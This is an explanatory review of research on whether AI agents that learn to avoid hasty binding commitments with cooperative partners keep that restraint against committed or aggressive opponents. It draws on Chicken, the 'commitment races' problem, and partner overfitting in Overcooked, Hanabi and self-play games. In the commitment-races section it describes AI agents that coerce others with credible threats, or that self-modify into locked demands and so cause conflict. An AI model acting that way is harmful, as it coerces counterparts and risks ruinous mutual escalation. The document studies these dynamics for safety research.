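# Does commitment restraint learned with cooperative partners survive an aggressive or committed opponent?

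## Commitment restraint and how a first-moving opponent tests it

Commitment restraint is an AI agent's disposition not to make binding strategic commitments before it has deliberated. These are moves that limit its later choices, such as a demand it cannot lower or a threat it cannot withdraw. The idea comes from research on conflict between advanced AI systems, where some authors fear that two capable agents could each lock in a position early and then be unable to escape a fight that neither wanted. An agent that deliberates first would avoid locking itself in too early. But if it learned restraint with cooperative partners, it is hard to say how it would respond to a stranger who opens with an ultimatum, a final offer whose refusal leaves both sides worse off. It might maintain its restraint, give in, or abandon restraint and escalate.

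### Why committing first can pay

The standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must choose whether to swerve or go straight. Each cell in the version below lists your payoff first and the other driver's second.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| You go straight | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

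A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. Your best response is to go straight if the other driver will swerve (+1 beats 0) and to swerve if the other driver will go straight (−1 beats −100). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, plus a mixed equilibrium in which both choose at random. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which includes Chicken among its tests of language models, gives the same three equilibria.

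The mixed outcome shows how much the size of the crash matters. Let q be the chance that the other driver goes straight. Swerving earns you −q on average, and going straight earns 1 − 101q. The two are equal when q is 1 percent, so anyone who puts the chance of meeting a determined driver above that should swerve.

Now suppose you see the other driver tear out the steering wheel and throw it from the window. The chance that their car goes straight is now 100 percent. You lose 1 if you swerve and 100 if you don't, so you swerve, and the other driver gains 1 because they gave up the ability to choose. Thomas Schelling made this effect central to his theory of bargaining in the 1960s. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises him as arguing that credible commitments can coerce opponents into backing down, as can a reputation for being unpredictable or even irrational.

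Throwing out your steering wheel works only if the other driver sees you do it while they still have theirs. If both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, both lose 100. Suppose there is a chance r that the other driver has already thrown theirs out without your seeing it, and that a driver who still has a wheel will swerve. Throwing out your wheel then earns 1 − 101r on average and keeping it earns −r, so the break-even point is again r = 1 percent. Committing is therefore a good bet only if you are nearly certain to be first, which means doing it very early, before you have learned much about the road or the other car.

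Commitment is not bad in itself. Game theorists study it with commitment games, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes as ordinary games with an added phase in which each player makes a commitment before acting. In some games a one-sided commitment leads to a better outcome for everyone, because ruling out a threat encourages the others to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, no one-sided commitment produces mutual cooperation. A later variant lets players skip the commitment phase, and commitment restraint amounts to doing so until one has thought the decision through.

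### The commitment races problem

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this logic to advanced AI. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in and would not retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat has been made, giving in leads to a better outcome than resisting, and the agent gives no weight to the fact that someone engineered the situation. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". When two of them meet, the one that binds itself first can largely dictate what the other does. Among people, reputation usually keeps this in check, because giving in once invites more demands. Kokotajlo thinks this check fails when the stakes are high enough or reputations matter little.

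In this argument, the order of moves depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent moves second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. Knowing about the other side therefore becomes a disadvantage, which Kokotajlo acknowledges is an odd result for agents that are supposed to be rational.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of commitment going wrong without a bully in the ordinary sense. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then alter themselves to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, but they sometimes recommend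 different splits. When the systems meet years later, each judges the other's demand to be bullying, and neither can stop the war that follows.

Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AI might not see this coming, because seeing it takes thought and the incentive is to commit before the thinking is done. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each one gains by committing early. He also argues that the rarity of ruinous threats among people today may not carry over to software, which can bind itself by altering its own code, something no human can do at will, and may be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain the problem is a big one.

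The strongest objection is that agents don't need to hurry to commit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that an agent can take as long as it likes over its commitment provided it does not look at the other side's commitment first. Each side thinks in private, settles on a demand near an even split, and attaches graded penalties in case the demands overlap. In the post's example, two sides that each insist on 51 percent of a pie end up with 47 percent each, a small loss. Within days the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent can gain by adding an exception to its rule, under which it yields to a counterpart that bound itself without foreseeing the exception. If sensible agents add it, a counterpart that binds itself thoughtlessly wins again, and the race resumes. So far as that exchange goes, there is still some pressure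 to commit early, and it favours the agents that think least before committing.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, turns this worry into a practical research plan. In one example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either has had time to verify what the other has done. In the Nash demand game, the textbook version of this situation, both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Each AI could instead make a demand that lapses if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni explains that agents may refuse to do this because a counterpart that knows they will back down has a reason to ask for more.

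One argument for early AI systems to hold off on commitments is that they will know less about bargaining than their successors, whom those commitments can also bind. DiGiovanni particularly worries that early systems will "hastily make crude commitments" and so lose access to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every side better off whatever strategies they started with. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes delay as the widely held view, but points out that some good deals exist only while both sides are still unsure how the future will go, so restraint can lose them.

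The larger difficulty is that restraint removes only the agent's own early commitment. If the opponent commits anyway, the restrained agent avoids the crash that happens when both sides commit, but it faces an opponent that can no longer swerve.

### What training with accommodating partners leaves open

An accommodating counterpart makes concessions, reciprocates and does not exploit patience. Reciprocation matters because if the partner swerved every time, an agent maximising only its own payoff would learn to go straight and collect the +1. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of tests in which trained agents meet strangers, includes bots that always yield in Chicken, and an agent scores highly against them by being aggressive. Teaching restraint therefore requires either a partner that answers aggression in kind on later rounds or a direct penalty on binding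 moves.

Suppose they manage it. The agent learns to wait and deliberate, its partners wait too, and the two sides settle. Waiting never costs it anything. Nor does it ever face a counterpart that has bound itself first, so nothing it would do in that situation affects its reward. More formally, two policies that choose the same actions in every situation that arises in training earn the same expected reward, however much they differ elsewhere. At least four policies fit:

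- **Wait always.** The agent goes on deliberating until the counterpart is ready to settle.
- **Wait, then yield.** It deliberates, and if the counterpart will not move, it gives way.
- **Wait unless provoked.** It deliberates with patient partners and binds itself in return when someone else does so first.
- **Resist conditionally.** It settles with anyone who will settle, and otherwise refuses often enough that pushing it around does not pay.

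With an accommodating partner all four end with both cars swerving and 0 for each driver. They come apart once the other driver has thrown away the wheel:

| Policy | What the agent does | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait always | Is still deliberating when the cars meet | −100 | −100 |
| Wait, then yield | Swerves | −1 | +1 |
| Wait unless provoked | Throws away its own wheel | −100 | −100 |
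| Resist conditionally | Usually swerves, holds course about 1 time in 101 | −1.98 on average | 0 on average |

The last row follows from the payoffs. Suppose the agent uses a simple form of partial refusal, holding its course with probability p. The committed driver's expected payoff is then 1 − 101p, which falls to zero at p = 1/101. At that rate, throwing out the wheel yields no more than the 0 from both swerving, and the agent's own average loss roughly doubles, from 1 to just under 2. The extra loss can benefit the agent only with counterparts who know the policy before they decide whether to commit, since a driver who has already thrown out the wheel can no longer respond.

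Three outcomes matter here. Capitulation is giving the counterpart what it demands because it demanded first or harder. Collapse of restraint means that the agent escalates or makes binding demands itself. Conditional resistance is cooperating by default while making exploitation unprofitable, and returning to cooperation when the exploitation stops. Capitulation is sometimes the best response, as when an agent plays a single game of chicken against a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel. The harm comes later, when other counterparts learn that the agent swerves and throw out their own wheels to exploit it.

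An agent has trained only with accommodating partners and learned to deliberate before it binds itself. The transfer question is which of the four policies it turns out to have learned when it meets a committed or an aggressive opponent. A committed opponent has locked in its position and will not respond to anything the agent does. An aggressive opponent pushes for more than an even share but may still respond to resistance.

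The training reward does not determine this, so it depends on what the model was like before the training, the learning method, and which examples happened to come up. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) raises the same difficulty for any attempt to shape an AI's conduct by fine-tuning (further training a finished model on chosen examples). Developers can fine-tune a model only on situations they can present to it. It is unclear whether the lesson carries over to strange future situations, and there is some reason to suspect that fine-tuning produces a shallow fix covering only the kinds of case developers can test.

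Committed and aggressive counterparts need separate treatment because they can look identical at the start but call for opposite responses. The Chicken scenarios in Melting Pot show this. Agents move around a small simulated world gathering red resources, which push them toward playing "hawk" (going straight), or green ones, which push them toward "dove" (swerving). The more of one colour an agent has gathered, the more committed it is to that choice when it meets another agent. In one scenario the partner is a bot that gathers plenty of red and plays hawk throughout, and the right response is dove. In another the bot also opens with hawk, but if the agent punishes it, it switches to tit-for-tat, copying whatever the agent did last. Agapiou and colleagues say a good agent in this second scenario hits back first and then takes turns with the bot. Neither always yielding nor always hitting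 back is therefore right in both scenarios.

The harm from a mistake depends on the payoffs. In Melting Pot, two hawks get 0 each, two doves get 3 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 2. An agent that answers a hawk by playing hawk loses 2 points in that round. If doing this once is enough to get the opponent to take turns, the agent then averages 3.5 points a round instead of the 2 it got by yielding, and it recovers the loss within two rounds. In a game where a crash scores −100, one deliberate collision loses 99 points more than swerving and saves 1 point a round afterwards, so the agent needs 99 peaceful rounds to break even. An agent that learned a good rule for retaliating in Melting Pot could therefore lose heavily by applying it in the second game.

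The choice of training partners can keep researchers from noticing any of this. In self-play, an agent trains against itself or a copy that learns alongside it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes how the policies of jointly trained agents co-adapt, sometimes so closely that they fail with agents from another run of the same algorithm. Researchers check for this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. Cross-play is a good test of whether partners share habits, but it could be badly misleading about restraint, because the agent from the other run has learned restraint too. Two patient agents would score well together, and researchers couldn't tell from that score how either would act against an opponent that had already committed. Training against a varied pool of partners, known as population-based training,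 helps only if some of those partners commit first.

### What experiments exist

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains commitment restraint with cooperative partners and then tests it against committed opponents, though several experiments come close.

Melting Pot's setup fits the second half of the question, how agents respond to an aggressive or committed opponent. Researchers train a group of agents together and then place them with bots they have never met, some of which are aggressive no matter what the agents do. Agapiou and colleagues also trained versions of their agents that shared reward with one another, which is one way to create cooperative training partners. On average, these versions did worse than the self-interested ones, though they did better in a few settings, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But no agent in the suite learned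 specifically to hold back from commitments, and the main measure is average reward, which doesn't show what an agent did to an aggressive bot or why.

The nearest case with language models is a contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-five teams built agents for haggling, strikes, alliances and a reality show whose mini-games include Chicken. The co-players were cooperative during development. The final test used unseen scenarios and co-players, and in some scenarios the co-players offered no opening for cooperation. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several participants said their agents had done markedly better during development. Scenarios that called for discouraging antisocial behaviour were among those that lowered scores, by between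 ten and twenty percentage points. This looks like a failure to transfer, and Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting. However, the settings changed along with the co-players, so the drop cannot be attributed to the co-players alone. The teams also did not train the model. They wrote code and prompts around a fixed one, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is small and old by present standards.

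Other studies each cover part of this question. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models toward cooperation and finds that they hold up against greedy agents, which are not the same as committed ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learn to find the best response to whoever they meet, and other agents then learn to extort them. Experimenters have also paired learning agents with an opponent that never yields in Chicken. DiGiovanni's agenda includes plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without weighing alternatives, or fail to deliberate when they have the time and tools. Those tests would measure whether restraint is present, and exposing it to a counterpart that moves first would be a further step. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues more generally that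 researchers use mixed-motive games, in which interests partly clash, to examine agents but too rarely to train them, even though the tools for such training now exist at scale.

Evidence on the transfer question therefore has to come from neighbouring cases, and how much each can show depends on four facts. The first is how the restraint arose, since a trained habit, a prompt instruction and a rule written by engineers may fail in different ways. The second is who the familiar partners were, because an agent that has already met a few hard bargainers no longer tests whether restraint learned only with cooperative partners survives. The third is what the new counterpart did, especially whether it had truly locked itself in or would have moved under pressure. The fourth is what followed, including the agent's behaviour as well as its score. In the Chicken table, the agent that kept its restraint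 by deliberating to the end and the agent that abandoned it by throwing out its own wheel both lost 100.

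## Laser tag, Overcooked and Hanabi: agents that play well only with familiar partners

The earliest related evidence is not about threats. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly found that agents that learn a game together play it well with each other but badly with newcomers, even newcomers who learned the same game in the same way. This is partner overfitting. It can disrupt even a task as simple as making soup with an unfamiliar partner who has the same goal, so restraint learned among patient partners might also depend on those partners.

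### How two agents settle on a private convention

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a lever game to illustrate the problem. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten identical levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. Strangers can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

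Now suppose an agent learns the game in self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. The more often the copy pulls a lever, the higher the agent's expected score for pulling the same one, so its best response is whichever lever the copy already favours. At first each of the ten levers has a probability near 10 percent, but not exactly 10, because a neural network starts from random weights. Say lever 4 starts at 11 percent. Its expected score is slightly higher than the rest, so the learning algorithm raises its probability. The copy is learning the same thing, which raises lever 4's expected score further. Eventually both agents pull lever 4 every time and earn the full point. A second run of the same program, with a different random seed to set its starting weights, can settle on lever 7 in the same way.

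The pair's score alone doesn't show any of this. When both copies use the same probabilities, their average score is the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which is 0.1 when all ten levers are equally likely and 1 when any single lever has all the probability. Scores therefore rise to the maximum of 1 both in the run that ended on lever 4 and in the run that ended on lever 7. But an agent from the first run and an agent from the second earn nothing together, however long they play. Scores from restraint training likewise don't show how an agent will do with an unfamiliar partner.

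Hu and colleagues then reduce one lever's reward to 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the nine full-value levers match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so both can find it without having met. Self-play agents don't settle on it, because a pair that trains together can always agree on a lever with a higher reward. Over 30 seeds, self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners and failed completely with agents from other pairs, while agents trained to expect a stranger scored 0.9 with both.

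Richer games offer many more ways to coordinate. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's hand except their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to tell one another about the colours and numbers of their cards. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which self-play leads agents to use "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". Such a meaning can start by coincidence. One agent says "blue" when the other happens to play its leftmost card, the team scores, and training strengthens both habits. After enough games, the hint has a meaning that isn't in the rules and that only those two agents know.

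### Laser tag and the first measurement

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much agents' performance depends on playing with familiar partners. Their main example was a simple game of laser tag. Two agents move around a small grid, each seeing only part of it, and fire beams of light. An agent that hits the other twice sends it back to a starting position and earns 1 point. The victim loses no points, so the pair's joint score over a game of 1,000 steps is the number of times either one sent the other back.

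The researchers trained several pairs of agents that differed only in their random seed. They then matched the first player from each run with the second player from every run and recorded the average joint scores in a square grid, which they call a joint policy correlation matrix. Scores for pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and scores for mixed pairs are in the other cells. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss from playing with an unfamiliar partner is (D − O) / D.

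| Game and map | Trained together (D) | Trained separately (O) | Loss | Loss after training against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

(On small3 the two averages as printed give a loss of 60.7 percent, slightly below the stated figure.)

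The loss grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw less of what was going on. This is plausibly because an agent that cannot see the other must guess where it is from the habits of its training partner. In the two games without tagging, strangers did almost as well as familiar partners, and Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because those tasks need no coordination. Whether training together causes partner overfitting therefore depends on how much the other agent's behavior affects an agent's best action. In bargaining, the best action depends almost entirely on what the other side does.

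The last column shows the results of their remedy, which was to train each agent against a changing mixture of policies at several levels of sophistication, the lowest of which acted at random. Most of the loss disappeared, though scores with familiar partners sometimes fell slightly, as on small2, where the score dropped from 30.44 to 28.20. Extra levels helped less and less. On small4 the loss was 24.6 percent with three levels, 15.6 percent with five and 15.0 percent with ten.

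### Overcooked and the headstrong cook

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with people in a simplified version they built of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. Their version has five kitchens, each with a different difficulty. One is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other. Another is a ring that they have to travel around without blocking each other.

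Some of the agents learned through self-play and others through population-based training. A third group trained with a model of a human player, which had learned to imitate recorded games between people, about 16 for each kitchen. The first two groups scored very well with partners of their own type. With a simulated human that none of the agents had played with before, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two types in the rest.

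The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agents would take only one exact route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In the ring kitchen, the agents usually played as if both cooks would go around in the same fixed direction. When a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues call these agents "headstrong", and they present the observations as speculation rather than measurement.

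To the other cook in Overcooked, an agent that won't step aside looks just like a committed opponent. But it has no way to bind itself, and it gains nothing by getting its way, since both cooks receive the same points. Its training partners went around the ring in the same direction as it did, so it never had to learn to step aside. Punishing it would be useless, because it has learned no response to punishment. A restrained agent that meets an unyielding stranger may therefore be unable to tell from the first few moves whether it faces a deliberate threat or a habit overfitted to the stranger's training partners.

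The people in this study adapted to the agents, which hid some of the agents' rigidity. Tests of restraint could have the same problem. If human testers adjust to whatever an agent does, the agent will look better at handling strangers than it is.

### Hanabi and the limits of cross-play

Hu and colleagues measured the same effect in Hanabi, where a perfect team score is 25. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds. Every pair of agents trained with the same method then played 10,000 games together. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder, at the time the best reinforcement learning method for the game. One variant also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was safe to play or discard.

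| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have almost identical scores in the middle column, so those scores alone would make the methods look equally good. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

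Other-Play, the researchers' method for preventing this, shuffles the colour names separately for each player during training, so that what one agent sees as blue may be red to the other. Agents drop conventions that give blue a special meaning, because these fail in training, but can keep ones that treat all colours alike. One of the worst partners among the Other-Play agents, for example, used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The method removes only habits that depend on features the designers thought to shuffle. It also has no obvious counterpart for restraint, because renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged, while replacing a partner that waits with one that commits first changes the agent's situation.

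The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. With the Other-Play bot, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games. With the best self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 percent. The sample is small, but the self-play bot did much worse with people than with agents from other seeds of its own training program, with which it had scored 20.99. Those agents evidently happened to share habits that people did not.

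Adding a player makes coordination harder even for Other-Play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their own partners, 17.36 with separately trained ones, and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players.

### Training with a crowd

The first attempts to fix partner overfitting by training with many partners failed. In Overcooked, population-based training had the same problems as self-play. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found that training a population did not produce good play with strangers. In hindsight, this did not surprise them, because the method would have to fail in the lever game as well. If twenty agents learn together, each does best by pulling the lever that the other nineteen favour, so the whole group drifts to one lever just as a pair does.

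Strouse and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2021, called Fictitious Co-Play. They train a set of self-play agents separately from different seeds, so that each settles on its own convention. They save copies of each agent at several stages of training, including early ones when it still played badly. Then they freeze these copies and train a new agent to do well with each of them. The frozen partners cannot drift towards the learner or each other, so the learner has to adapt to them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes the resulting pool as simulating a diverse population with varied levels of skill.

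Partners who vary in skill can still all have the same aim. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows this in a kitchen where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every agent in the pool learns to make onion soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent therefore never trains with a partner who wants something else, and when it is paired with a person who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes, it ruins the person's soup.

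Another method, CoMeDi, creates varied partners by training each new one to score badly with the earlier ones, with a safeguard against partners that just sabotage the game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested it with 25 people in the ring kitchen. The convention that ordinary self-play would have found worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

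A pool of patient agents would likewise contain none that commit first, though the saved copies might partly fill that gap. An agent still learning restraint will sometimes commit too early, so if the pool includes copies from that stage, the learner will meet some agents that commit first. But an opponent that had learned to profit from committing could time its commitments much better than those copies do.

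### Where these benchmarks stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Overcooked and Hanabi, and methods that were new in 2020 and 2021 are now baselines. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) used adversarial training, which searches for partners that the agent plays badly with. Its 40 human participants played only the two most complex kitchens, one of which allows two different dishes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. Its own method, which varies both kitchens and partners, did better than the baselines. Carroll and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2019, reasoning that an agent trained in arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of working together.

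The best cross-play score between seeds in Hanabi now comes from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), which gives agents a much larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices random during training. In the lever game, a bonus like this stops a small early lead from growing into a fixed habit. The paper proves that with a large enough bonus, an idealised learning process reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, so agents from different runs play as well together as they do with their own partners. It also gives examples of games in which this method fails to find the best policy that strangers could share.

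Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether tests can fairly use agents from different seeds of one program in place of agents that different teams build. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a newer cooperative game that its makers propose as an alternative to Hanabi, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, not a meaningful difference.

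That result is encouraging for cross-play, at least in the one game and with the one method they tested. It assumes that both teams have agreed on the method beforehand. Wolski and colleagues adopt this assumption openly because it defines the problem they study, and it suits engineers who want their products to cooperate. The assumption fails when an opponent plans to commit first, because that opponent has not agreed to use the method.

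### Competitive games

There is reason to expect unfamiliar opponents to cause less trouble in purely competitive games. Carroll and colleagues argue that an agent trained for competition plans for its opponent's best move, so it does at least as well if the opponent plays anything else. In their example, the agent takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a shared-reward game, an agent that counts on its partner aims for 8 and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake. They offer this as an explanation of why self-play agents could beat human experts at Go without training with people.

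In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) shows that training does not always provide that protection. Two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. Either can also lock a tile so the other can never repaint it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh tested one of the agents against an opponent it had never trained against, which moved at random. After 8,000 games of self-play, the agent won 73.5 percent of the time. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6 percent, far less than it would have won by moving at random itself. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent throughout.

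Singh attributes the collapse to mutual adaptation. Each agent keeps adapting to the other's latest habits, so both become specialists in beating one opponent. The score between them stays level because they improve against each other at about the same pace. Singh describes the end state as an equilibrium between two narrow policies. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even against any opponent, so policies that collapse like this cannot be an equilibrium of the game itself. The worst-case reasoning about Go depends on training getting close to an equilibrium strategy, which did not happen here.

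The collapse comes from a single training run, so its exact size means little. The repair is better supported because it was tested across ten seeds. Singh replaced the training partner with a random player in 20 percent of games, and the agents then won an average of 77.1 percent of games against a random opponent, with a range of 55.7 to 93.9 percent. A separate run, which left out a step that puts the agent's inputs on a common scale, shows that the win rate against the training partner can mislead in another way. The agent won nearly every game against its partner by game 8,400 but finished with a win rate of 12.6 percent against a random player.

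The locks are a simple form of commitment, since nobody can undo them. But the win rate does not show whether the agents locked tiles too early, too late or in the wrong places when the opponent was unfamiliar. The random opponent was also not aggressive or committed, and merely being different was enough to lower the agents' win rate.

### Evidence in favour of self-play

In two other studies, self-play produced better results than the alternatives tested. In *MARSHAL* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on simple games and compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. The model trained against the tic-tac-toe expert, a search program, scored higher at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model (88.0 versus 75.3 when moving first, on a scale where 100 is perfect play). It did worse at Connect Four, a related game it had not trained on (20.4 versus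 30.7), and much worse at a simple version of Hanabi (12.2 versus 29.8).

The poker result was more extreme. The fixed expert played an exact equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker, a miniature version of the game. The model trained against it did slightly worse than the self-play model at Kuhn poker and scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to static opponents, but their tests mostly show models failing at other games, not against new opponents in the same game. The zeros also suggest that the training damaged the model's general ability to play. One possible cause is that an equilibrium opponent does about equally well against many replies, which leaves the learner little to learn from.

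In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) studied Big 2, a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. The agent trained against its current self, against a pool of up to 20 saved copies of itself, or only against a hand-written strategy called Smart. It then played 1,000 games against each of three kinds of opponent. A player no better than the rest would win 25 percent of games.

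| Trained against | Wins against random players | Wins against greedy players | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool of saved copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Oddly, the agent that trained only against Smart was the worst of the three at beating Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps steering the game into the same few situations, so the learner sees too few others. The advantage of current self-play over the pool is much less certain. With 1,000 games for each figure, the margin of 2.9 points against Smart is only about 1.3 standard errors, and each agent comes from one training run. However, self-play also did better than the pool with a second learning algorithm. Patwa also notes that these agents trained for only a few hours on a laptop, and that longer training might favour variety.

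A simulated drone chase gave the opposite result. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) had both sides play half of their training games against the latest opponent and half against a pool of past ones, weighted towards the hardest. They report that this gave more robust policies. Each side trained for 5 billion steps, and the longer training may be partly why variety helped.

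These findings conflict less than they seem to. The clearest failures in *MARSHAL* and Big 2 come from practising against one opponent that never changes, while the collapse in *Territory Paint Wars* comes from practising against one opponent that changes only in response to the learner. This matters for restraint because an agent trained with patient partners and a single scripted bully might learn to handle that script and little else.

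### What carries over to restraint

Conventions about restraint should form in the same way, because the process does not depend on what the convention is about. Among patient partners, a pause can become a signal: when one agent waits, the other makes a fair offer because it has learned that waiting comes before one. A stranger might take the same pause as a sign that the agent wants to avoid a fight, and ask for more. The agent would then lose the fair offer that made waiting worthwhile, and its developers could not have predicted this from its training score.

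These games cannot show which way restraint would fail. In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players receive the same reward, so neither can gain by issuing an ultimatum, and an agent that does badly has failed to coordinate. In *Territory Paint Wars* and Big 2, there is no deal worth waiting for and no shared disaster to avoid, so an agent that does badly has just lost. Capitulation and collapse of restraint are meaningful only where the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide. None of the agents had learned restraint, and the unfamiliar players they met were agents from other runs, people, and random or scripted players. None of those players had locked in a demand to extract a concession.

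Laser tag is closer to a mixed game, but its joint score would be a poor measure of restraint. In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, two restrained agents earn 3 each, for a total of 6. If one of them meets a committed hawk and gives in, it earns 2 and the hawk earns 5. The total rises to 7, a gain of 17 percent by the laser tag formula, although the restrained agent's own payoff has fallen by a third. If it escalates instead, both get nothing and the formula gives a loss of 100 percent. A developer who relied on that formula would conclude that giving in was the best outcome. Lanctot and colleagues also define a version of their measure that calculates each player's loss separately, and a test of restraint would need at least that.

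## Learning agents in Chicken against a driver who will not swerve

Chicken tests restraint better than Overcooked or Hanabi because one player can gain by refusing to swerve. Researchers have matched learning agents in this game with opponents that always go straight, and have told language models that the other side has already committed itself. None of these agents had first learned commitment restraint, so the experiments show how agents without it respond to commitment, and how an agent can become committed through learning alone.

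### Why one of two ordinary learners ends up yielding

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) had pairs of agents play Chicken repeatedly and adjust their policies after every round. If both drivers swerve, each gets 30 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 30.

The simplest agents were naive learners, which treat the other driver's policy as fixed and shift their own towards whatever earns more against it. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, swerving earns 30 − 30q and going straight earns 40 − 70q. A naive learner therefore shifts towards going straight when q is below one quarter and towards swerving when q is above it.

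Suppose both drivers start by going straight about half the time. Both shift towards swerving, but their starting policies are never exactly the same. The driver who goes straight slightly less often faces the more dangerous opponent, so it shifts faster and is the first to go straight less than a quarter of the time. From then on, the other driver does better by going straight, and the more it does so, the more the first driver gains by swerving. Hutter found that one naive learner ends up always going straight and the other always swerving, and that small initial differences determine which driver does which. They average 20 points each, 10 fewer than if both had swerved.

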